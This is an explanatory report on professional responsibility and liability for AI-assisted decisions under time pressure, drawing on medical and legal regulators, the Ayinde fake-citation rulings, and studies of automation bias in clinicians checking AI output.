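# Professional responsibility for AI-assisted decisions under pressure to save time

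## Responsibility, accountability and liability when a professional uses AI

Professional responsibility for AI-assisted decisions concerns what a doctor, nurse, lawyer, social worker or other qualified person must answer for when software has produced part of a decision, for example by analysing an image, recommending a treatment or writing up a meeting. Professional bodies generally hold that the person who makes or signs the decision remains responsible for it. Employers often buy this software to save time, but the time saved can include the minutes the professional would have spent checking its output. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

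In an invented case, meant to be ordinary, a hospital employs a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. She opens a chest scan that the hospital's AI tool has already analysed without marking any suspicious areas. She looks through the images, sees nothing of concern, and signs a report that the lungs are clear. A year later the patient has advanced cancer, and a colleague who goes back to the first scan can see a small tumour on it.

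### Four questions about one missed tumour

People who ask who is responsible for the missed tumour may want to know who caused the harm, whose task it was to prevent it, who has to explain it, or who has to pay.

Causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the radiologist had seen the tumour, the patient could have started treatment a year earlier, so the radiologist's error is probably a cause. The tool's error may also be a cause, if a mark on the image would have made her look longer at that part of the lung. The hospital's decision to put so many scans on her list that day may be a third, since one cause doesn't exclude the others. An error can also do no harm, because some tumours are beyond treatment by the time anyone could see them. Proving causation in court is hard. In Health Tech World's trade report *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*,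 the experts say that a patient who sues over an AI tool has little access to information about how the system works, may struggle to suggest a reasonable alternative design, and has to prove that the AI caused the outcome.

A person is responsible for a decision when it is their task to make it well and others can fairly praise or blame them for it. One condition can hold without the other. Reading the scan was the radiologist's task, but whether it is fair to blame her for missing the tumour depends on whether a competent reader would have seen it, how long she had, and whether anyone had told her that the tool was weak on small tumours. A hospital policy can assign her the task, but it cannot make it fair to blame her. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an advisory body set up by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, took a similar view.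 *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the industry association techUK, paraphrases the commission's principle as saying that nobody should be left responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on.

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, such as a patient, an employer or a regulator. The radiologist will have to say why she reported clear lungs. If she answers that the tool found nothing, she has explained part of what happened but hasn't yet justified the report, because she signed for her own reading of the scan.

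Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear another legal penalty for it. In English and American law, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care, and caused damage by doing so. The standard of care is the skill and care the law expects of a competent professional in the same role. If competent radiologists would often have missed the same tumour, the claim may fail for lack of negligence even if the miss caused harm. *AI In Healthcare*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, reports that a UK legal taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the tool itself cannot be liable. The loss therefore falls on a person or organisation, and it stays with the patient if no claim succeeds.

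A person can have responsibility, accountability or liability without the other two. An engineer at the company that made the tool decided how suspicious an area must look before the tool marks it. He has only responsibility, because the decision was his task and colleagues can fairly blame him if he made it carelessly, but the patient has no right to question him and would sue his company rather than him. The hospital's medical director, who arrived last month, has only accountability, because she must account to the patient's family for a report she neither wrote nor supervised. A doctor in a private radiology partnership can have only liability if her partner misreads a scan while she is on holiday, because partnership law can make her pay for the error.

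### Who controls what

The radiologist controls how closely she reads the scan, whether she accepts the tool's result, whether she asks a colleague, and whether she signs. She usually did not choose the tool and cannot see how it reached its result.

The radiologist's employer chose the AI tool and decides how it fits into the working day, what training staff get, how many scans go on a list and how many radiologists share that list. An employer is generally legally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even when the employer was careful. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which makes a patient's legal claim against the hospital less direct.

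The developer controls the tool's training data, the warnings in the manual, later updates and, often, the threshold at which the tool marks an area. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but also marks more harmless shadows, which the radiologist must spend time dismissing. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, before the radiologist opens the first scan, how to balance missed tumours against her working time.

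The contract between developer and employer may move liability from one to the other, and the radiologist is normally not a party to it. The Commission recommended that these contracts state who delivers which risk controls (recommendation 28 of 44, as summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). This is partly so that frontline staff do not carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support, according to a trade news report, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

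In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and sets their professional standards, while the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which set up the Commission, approves devices. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the GMC holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, and expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work. It can act against a doctor's registration but has no such power over a software company. The division of responsibility is less settled in the United States, where Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, consider it unclear who has to set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong. They wrote as the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition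 for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry.

Insurers and indemnity schemes pay claims. They decide whom to cover and on what terms, and often whether to settle a claim or fight it. A state scheme covers negligence claims against National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England, and doctors can also join organisations such as Medical Protection. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's warning that a clinician could become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the legal blame for harm that others helped to cause. It was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on product liability law, under which injured people sue manufacturers. Medical Protection has an interest here, because its members would bear less of the blame if developers bore more.

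Between 77% and 88% of respondents in every group that answered the National Commission's call for evidence found the legal framework on liability insufficient or full of significant gaps, according to Mondaq. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so the figures show dissatisfaction among people with a stake in the matter, not across the professions. The government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations in October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response brings no immediate legal changes, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

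### Four ways AI enters the work

What a professional certifies by signing depends on whether the AI flagged or recommended something, drafted a record, or acted first and then asked for approval.

A flagging tool marks a place or a case for attention and leaves a human to decide what the mark means. The NHS already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), and the tool in the radiologist's case is of the same general kind. Her signature covers the whole scan, including every area the tool left unmarked. She can examine a mark and reject it, but she can check a blank result only by reading the scan as she would have without the tool, which saves her no reading time.

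Some programs recommend an action, such as a dose, a hospital admission, or a social worker's visit to a family. By signing, the professional certifies that the recommendation suits this particular person and that she has reasons for it beyond the program's output. If she acts against the recommendation, her decision is called an override.

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation or meeting and drafts the record for the professional to approve. By approving the draft, she certifies that everything in it happened and that nothing important is missing. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, which are at least visible in the text. To find an omission, she has to compare the draft with her own memory of the conversation, which is worse in the evening than it was in the morning. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate scribes as medical devices if their makers intend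 them solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. No device regulator has assessed those products before they reach the consulting room, so catching errors depends more on the clinician's review.

Some systems carry out a chain of steps and then ask a human to approve the result. One might read a test result, choose a follow-up appointment, write a message to the patient and ask a doctor to confirm it all. Similarly, an AI agent might change a program, run the tests and ask a software engineer to accept the change. The person who approves certifies that the result should stand and implies that the steps behind it were sound, though she may have seen none of them. The doctor also ends up deciding only whether she has a reason to stop what is already under way, instead of deciding what should be done for the patient.

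Use of such tools is common, though surveys count it in different ways. The American Medical Association found that 66% of the physicians it surveyed in 2024 used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% the year before. In Britain, 28% of the general practitioners who answered a 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, used AI at work. These percentages don't measure how much doctors rely on the tools, because a doctor who occasionally uses AI to translate a letter counts the same as one who uses it for every patient.

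### Checks, and the time they take

Assurance checks consist of output checks and system audits. In an output check, a professional compares one AI output with the case before acting on it or signing it. The radiologist does this by reading the scan. A system audit is a periodic check of how well an AI tool and its users perform together on a sample of local cases.

Output checks and audits cannot replace each other. Suppose that one scan in a hundred shows a tumour and that the tool misses one tumour in ten. A radiologist who reads fifty scans a day will then see a scan with a tumour that the tool has missed about once in twenty working days. In between, the tool's blank results will all seem right to her. If she misses the tumour as well, the error may go unnoticed for a year. So her daily experience is a poor guide to how often the tool fails. An audit of 10,000 past scans would contain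 about a hundred tumours and about ten misses. That is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, since ten misses in a hundred are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. But the audit would come too late for the patients in the sample, whom only an output check could have helped.

Audits also have to be repeated. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says in the MHRA announcement that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the claim is plausible because a new scanner or a different mix of patients can create conditions in which the developer did not test the tool.

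Both checks take working time, and the employer largely decides whether that time is available. Protected time is working time that is reserved for assurance checks and that the employer may not fill with other work. Efficiency pressure means targets, schedules, staffing levels or expectations that reward speed and leave less time for checking, and it can arise without any bad motive. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, speaks of AI releasing clinicians' time for the human side of their work with patients. That is a good use of the time saved, but if all of it goes there, none is left for checks.

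The central problem is that the professional still signs the work but has less time to do it. Suppose the radiologist needs twelve minutes per scan, nine to read it and three to dictate the report, and so reads forty scans in eight hours. The hospital buys a tool that marks the images and drafts the report. Because she no longer has to dictate, the hospital allows nine minutes per scan and raises her list to fifty-three. But she also needs two minutes to check the draft and the marks, so each scan takes eleven minutes. Over the day she is short by about an hour and three quarters, and she has to stay late, leave scans unread, read faster or check less. If she reads faster or checks less, all fifty-three reports still go out on time with her name on them, and neither the patient nor the doctor who ordered the scan can tell from the report which part of the work she shortened.

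## Why professionals are told that the decision remains theirs

A radiologist in Britain who signs fifty-three reports in a day answers to the General Medical Council (GMC) for every one of them, whether or not software helped write it. The GMC applies its ordinary standards to AI and has no separate code for it. She must work within her competence, discuss a tool's uncertainties with patients whose care it affects, and report any incident in which software puts someone at risk. The GMC also expects her to raise a concern if she believes a system her hospital has asked her to use may harm patients.

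The GMC accepts that many doctors take no part in developing, buying or updating these tools. Its rule is that anyone who did take part, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, stays responsible for that work, but it can enforce this only against doctors and others on its register. If a consultant at the hospital tested the chest-scan tool carelessly, the GMC could investigate him, but it could not investigate a manager without medical registration who bought the tool.

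Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions. Before they use an AI output or put it in the record, they should check "as far as is reasonably practicable" that it is accurate and suits the individual patient. They need not be experts in AI, but they should know what a tool is for and what its main limitations are. If neither the employer nor a professional body has approved the tool, the doctor has to take reasonable steps to establish that it is safe. The Council does not define "reasonably practicable". The phrase could mean only that a doctor need not redo a laboratory analysis by hand, or it could also mean that a doctor with nine minutes per patient may check less than one with fifteen. On the second reading, an employer's timetable would determine how much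 checking a doctor has to do.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the state boards that license physicians in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is not binding, but the boards behind it can discipline physicians, as a commentary on the legal site JD Supra points out. The FSMB considers the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give her own reasons for doing so, and following it without any may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Whatever she decides, she has to record how she used the output. The FSMB wants her reasons in writing only if she departs from the recommendation, so on a crowded day agreeing with the program takes slightly less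 work than disagreeing.

The FSMB also says that physicians' old duty to keep adequate medical records applies when they use AI scribes. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019, and a physician who lets a scribe's errors into the notes will probably have to account for them.

American lawyers work under similar rules, with more detail on supervision. The American Bar Association (ABA) drafts model rules of conduct, which the states adopt in their own versions, and publishes opinions on how to apply them. Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on generative AI, says that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of contracts does not have to read every contract if she has already tested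 the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This kind of system audit replaces some output checks and saves a great deal of time, but a small test is weak evidence of accuracy. A lawyer who checks thirty summaries and finds no mistakes still cannot rule out that the tool gets nearly one in ten wrong.

The ABA's rules 5.1 and 5.3 require the partners who run a firm, and anyone who directly supervises a colleague's work, to make reasonable efforts to keep the lawyers and other staff under them within the rules. Opinion 512 applies these duties to AI, so managers must set a clear policy on its use and supervisors must make sure staff are trained. A supervisor answers for a colleague's breach if she ordered it, approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A junior lawyer is still bound by the rules when following instructions, unless the question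 of duty was arguable and the senior lawyer resolved it reasonably. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours the tool saved her.

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal on the drawings for a bridge or a building, and may seal only work done in her "responsible charge". This means that she directed the work herself or, where a state's rules allow it, reviewed it thoroughly enough to adopt it as her own. The National Society of Professional Engineers likewise forbids its members to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who seals drawings unread commits misconduct under this rule even if the bridge never fails. If medicine worked the same way, a board would not have to wait for a missed tumour before asking how the radiologist read fifty-three scans in eight hours.

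### How regulators and courts enforce the rules

Few complaints about AI have reached British health regulators. According to the health service journal HSJ (2026), the General Medical Council received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025, each against a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage, the initial sift, and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one more by early July 2026. One of the five went to a full investigation.

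*Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year* (Dean, 2026) reported that the GMC received a total of 13,645 concerns about doctors in 2025. About one in 1,700 was therefore about AI. This low rate is weak evidence that doctors use AI well, because most concerns come from members of the public, and patients often don't know that an AI tool played a part in a decision, let alone whether the doctor checked its output.

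A false legal citation is much easier to catch because the opposing lawyer looks for the case, fails to find it, and has a strong reason to tell the judge. So the courts have dealt with AI errors far more often than the health regulators have. The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the court heard two cases together under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court.

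In one case, a pupil (trainee) barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that do not exist. When the council's solicitor could not find them, the barrister drafted a reply that played down the false citations as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had instructed her sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. She denied knowingly using AI. The High Court saw only two likely explanations, that she had deliberately included fake cases or that she had used AI and untruthfully denied it.

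In the other case, a businessman was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. The court received forty-five citations, eighteen of them to cases that do not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

The High Court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research has a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, just as she is responsible for a trainee's work.

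The judges also said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and meets these duties, and that in later cases the court will ask whether they did. A commentary for law firms, Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*, advises managers to keep evidence of training, approved tools and oversight. The Bar Council and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had both warned about false AI output by early 2024, but the court concluded that guidance alone was insufficient.

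The court considered the conduct of others as well as the person who had signed. It found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to, partly because a case against her alone could not deal with possible failings by those who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. Her chambers disputed that her supervision had been inadequate. The court referred her to her regulator and asked it to consider her supervisors' conduct. It also referred the law centre's solicitor, whose response to the council's warning had been inadequate, and the businessman's solicitor and his firm. The law centre's paralegal, who had sent the reply to the council, was not at fault, because she had passed every query to the barrister or to her own supervisor and followed his instructions.

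Cases have continued since then. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations And Professional Liability* describes a 2026 immigration ruling in which an adviser had cited a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. He first denied using AI, but later accepted that Google's AI-assisted search might have produced it. A professional can break a rule about checking AI output without realising that he is using AI, which is a good reason for the Medical Council of New Zealand's advice that doctors should know which of their tools involve AI. Large firms make these mistakes too. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA in May 2026 over "hallucinations", the usual term for material that AI invents, in a court case.

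In a warning notice in August 2026, the SRA told solicitors to check everything they put before a court, supervise work done for clients, and remain accountable for whatever they produce with AI. In September, news emerged of the first decision on AI-generated citations by the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears serious cases against solicitors. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* reports that a registered foreign lawyer, defending himself against charges that followed a criminal conviction, gave false citations in his written answer. When the SRA pointed out the errors and directed him to the Ayinde ruling, he used AI again to write his explanation, which contained further false material.

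A lawyer who used fake AI-generated cases to defend himself at a disciplinary tribunal said he was used to working under supervision and lacked the expertise to verify the output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyer used fake AI cases to defend himself at disciplinary tribunal* (2026). The tribunal rejected this explanation, struck him off, and said it would have done so for the AI-related misconduct alone. But it gave great weight to the fact that he repeated the misconduct, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to a lawyer who made one such mistake and admitted it immediately.

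*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed seventy-six confirmed or suspected British cases by 3 September 2026. The count gives no error rate because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepared with AI and checked properly.

### The argument for one answerable person

The argument for making one named professional responsible for the whole decision, whatever tools she used, has four premises. The client relies on a licensed person, and that person knows the client's case. People take more care over decisions they will have to answer for. When several people share a duty, each may leave it to the others.

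In *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, Blomfield sees courts in Britain, Canada and Australia moving towards a strict responsibility that lawyers cannot delegate. Blomfield is right about the duty to check, which the judges in Ayinde would not let a lawyer pass to software, a client or a colleague. But they did not treat the signatory as the only person responsible. The GMC holds developers and employers responsible for their own part of the work, and the ABA gives duties to managers. The view that the signatory alone is responsible goes further than any of these positions, so it needs a good argument.

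Patients know that someone has tested a licensed doctor's competence and can stop her practising. Software cannot hold a licence, and the Medical Council of New Zealand states that a doctor's registration cannot pass to an AI system. If no licensed person adopts the software's output as her own judgement, the patient loses that protection. But the man with the missed tumour probably didn't choose his radiologist and may never have met her. He went to a hospital and relied on it to employ enough radiologists and to buy tools that work. He relied on both the radiologist and the hospital, and that is an equally good reason to hold each of them answerable.

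The premise that professionals know their cases is strongest when they took part in them. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health and social care regulators. Some participants saw nothing new in AI scribes, because doctors have long dictated notes for someone else to type and have always had to check the result. The comparison holds for accuracy, since a doctor who was in the room can recognise a false statement in the draft. It is weaker for omissions, because a typist types what the doctor has already chosen to record, whereas an AI scribe selects what to record. The thirty-eight participants were mainly regulators and members of the public. The organisers had not invited the professions that use the tools, so nobody was there to speak for them about how they check drafts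 in practice.

Knowing the patient helps less when a doctor cannot see how a tool reached its output. The FSMB does not want boards to forbid these "black box" programs, which may benefit patients. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain every step, but expects her to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the program arrived at its output and to say why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. She can often justify her decision without knowing how the program works. If it recommends a dose, for example, she can compare that dose with the patient's weight and kidney function and the published range. The requirement to offer an interpretation is harder to defend, because she has no way to test her interpretation and may only be supplying a plausible story.

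Sometimes a doctor cannot even justify her decision. Suppose a program warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate overnight, but the doctor and nurse find nothing wrong at the bedside. They cannot judge the warning from what they know of the patient, because a program that flagged only what they could already see would be of little use. The program's record would be a good reason to act if, for instance, thirty of the last hundred patients it flagged on that ward got worse. A doctor cannot work that out from one patient, so the hospital has to compile the figures. The FSMB recommends that hospitals give physicians performance reports on the tools they select. If the hospital provides none, the doctor cannot give the reasons the FSMB expects, however well she knows the patient.

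Lawyers rarely have this difficulty with citations. A lawyer can check whether a case exists by searching the National Archives' database, without knowing anything about language models. Checking whether a real case supports her argument takes longer, but she can do it by reading the case. The strict duty in Ayinde suits work like this, which can be checked against an authoritative source. It is poorly suited to predictions about patients, because there is no such source to check them against.

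Some experimental evidence supports the premise that being answerable makes people careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, studied people using an automated aid on a simulated task. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. But a professional with a heavy workload also has to account for her speed, usually much sooner than for her accuracy. For example, a hospital knows by the evening how many scans a radiologist read that day, but may not learn for a year which tumours she missed.

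The legal cases are less encouraging. Lawyers already had warnings from their regulators when the Ayinde cases arose, and the struck-off lawyer repeated his mistake while answering for it. But these are only the failures. Many other lawyers may have checked their citations because they had read about such cases, and no count would include them. The GMC received eight complaints about AI in a year, so whatever care doctors take over AI output must come mostly from conscience, habit or fear of a lawsuit, rather than fear of the regulator. Care also takes time, and whether professionals catch errors when they are short of time is a separate question.

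Both Ayinde cases support the worry about gaps. In one, the businessman relied on his research tools and his solicitor relied on him. In the other, the law centre relied on its barrister and had not routinely checked the cases she cited. Each assumed that someone else had done the checking. In both cases one professional had signed the document, but that did not close the gap. The law centre responded by telling its staff to check every citation a barrister sends them, which makes a second person responsible for a task that had belonged to the signatory alone.

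Gaps in responsibility are a reason to give each task to a named person, but not to give every task to the same person. The radiologist can answer for her reading of the scan, while one named manager answers for the length of her list and another for the system audit. If the hospital treats her signature as covering everything, the manager has less reason to check whether she has nine minutes for work that takes eleven, and nobody is assigned to find out how often the tool misses a tumour. One group at the workshop that Smith and colleagues describe raised a similar doubt about reporting, asking whether a duty on clinicians to find a tool's faults would shift responsibility away from the developers.

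## Whether human checking catches AI errors when time is short

A duty to check AI output protects patients and clients only if the checks catch errors. To catch them, the professional needs evidence about the case that did not come from the AI, the skill to judge that evidence, enough time to compare it with the output, and the power to change the result. A radiologist with the images and fifteen years of experience still isn't checking much if she has forty seconds per scan, or if the report has already gone to the ward. She can click "approve" without comparing anything.

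### Two checks, step by step

Suppose a social worker has spent an hour with a mother and her teenage son, and an AI scribe has drafted the record. Before opening the draft, she writes down what mattered: the boy has stopped going to school, the mother's partner has moved back in, and she has promised to ring the school by Thursday. She then checks whether the draft leaves out any of these points.

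Next she checks each sentence of the draft to see whether anyone said it, and who. She spends most of her time on statements that could change what happens to the family, such as a threat, a date or a denial, because a missing "not" reverses the meaning. Where her memory is unclear, she plays back the recording if the council keeps one, or rings the mother. Then she corrects the draft and signs it. She does this on the day of the visit if she can, because she relies mostly on memory.

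A radiologist checking an AI tool's marks on a scan has the evidence on her screen, and the main danger is the order in which she looks at it. If the marks are visible from the start, her eyes may go to them first, and she may spend less time on a scan that has none. To keep her judgement independent, she reads the images with the marks hidden and notes her findings. She then turns the marks on, examines each marked area, compares it with the patient's earlier scans, and decides whether it is a tumour, a harmless shadow or something that needs another test. She looks again at anything she found that the tool did not mark, but she does not drop a finding merely because it has no mark. Then she writes the report.

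### Why people miss errors they could have seen

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a professional overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, which may be what happened with the missed tumour. In a commission error, the professional accepts a wrong output, such as a wrong dose, without examining it critically. The paper cites a 2017 meta-analysis of older decision-support software in which wrong output raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

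Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Researchers can measure how far a person moves towards an AI's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − own first answer)

A pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue samples, might estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. If she then sees an AI estimate of 40% and changes hers to 30%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. That can be sensible, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one, but it isn't sensible when the advice is bad. Pathologists in a study by Rosbach and colleagues gave less weight to the AI's poorer estimates but still moved towards them.

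Vigilance, the ability to stay alert over a long stretch of similar work, declines when errors are rare. Pharmacists face this problem when they compare the pills in each filled bottle with the prescription. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time on this check. The AI tool that the researchers built to help identified 98.46% of pills correctly, so a pharmacist using it would meet an AI error about once in sixty-five bottles. After sixty correct results in a row, she has had no recent reason to look hard at the next one. A more accurate tool lengthens these runs, so it may reduce both the number of errors and her chance of catching those that remain.

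Users also defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This means professionals check least where they have the fewest other ways of finding out that the program is wrong.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a twenty-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for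 three of the six cases.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors in the other cases did not affect performance on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points, twice the overall difference. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, and about 30% in each group did not consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss among those who did consult it was therefore probably larger.

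The doctors had twelve and a half minutes per case, more than a British GP's usual ten-minute appointment, so haste is not an obvious explanation. The control group had good AI advice and no group worked without AI, so the trial did not test whether doctors do worse with an unreliable AI assistant than with none.

Other experiments did measure accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved accuracy, while wrong support pushed it significantly below the unaided level. Lester and colleagues found a similar drop with one kind of AI error. Thirty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without. Without help, they accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised them to reject such a bottle, they accepted 81.2% if the tool gave only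 advice, and 86.2% if it also displayed how certain it was.

Approving the wrong drug is the more dangerous error. Working alone, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of misfilled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists shown only its advice rejected 76.7%, and those also shown its certainty rejected 83.3%. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's certainty protected against bad advice. But each group had fifteen pharmacists who each saw only two such bottles, so the percentages correspond to 23 and 25 rejections out of 30. A difference of two bottles is too small to support the conclusion.

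Experience helps radiologists catch AI errors, but even very experienced radiologists miss many. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked twenty-seven radiologists to rate fifty mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

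Citations seem likely to help people catch AI errors, since they give the reader something to check the answer against. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each doctor answered sixteen questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 correct answers.

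In 48 of these decisions, the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong. She kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. Some of this difference may arise because questions with misleading sources are harder. Still, a citation from the AI is plausibly weaker protection than evidence the doctor found herself, because the same program produced the answer and selected the passage that seems to support it. Explanations have a similar weakness. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

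A warning can help if it comes from a source other than the AI being checked. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three. One group saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be small. The traffic light also saved the doctors the work of deciding which answers to doubt, but its reliability depends on the three models, which may miss the same errors as ChatGPT-5.1.

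### When AI help improved accuracy

An AI tool can lead people into errors and still make them more accurate on average. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI raised readers' scores from 68.9% to 90.0% on a standard measure of how well they told normal from abnormal findings, yet the readers also missed 70% of the abnormalities that the AI missed. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists identified 66.8% of liver metastases (tumours that have spread to the liver) with AI and 62.5% without it, and they raised no more false alarms. A hospital that banned such tools because of automation bias would probably miss more tumours.

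Some studies have found little automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell with AI in only 32 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.6%. Twelve of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The overall rate was very low mostly because the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and such harm occurred about once for every ten of those errors.

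Radiologists can also be good at recognising when a tool is wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined the 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76, and in most of those the AI had missed a fracture. This is encouraging, but it leaves out cases where most of the radiologists accepted an error by the AI. It also depends on a majority of radiologists, whereas a patient usually has only one.

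Professionals may be less sceptical of AI than they believe. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists about software that detects bleeding in the brain. Only two of the sixty-five respondents said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment might have said the same beforehand. But those in the survey used the tool daily and found that it raised too many false alarms, so they may well have learned to resist it.

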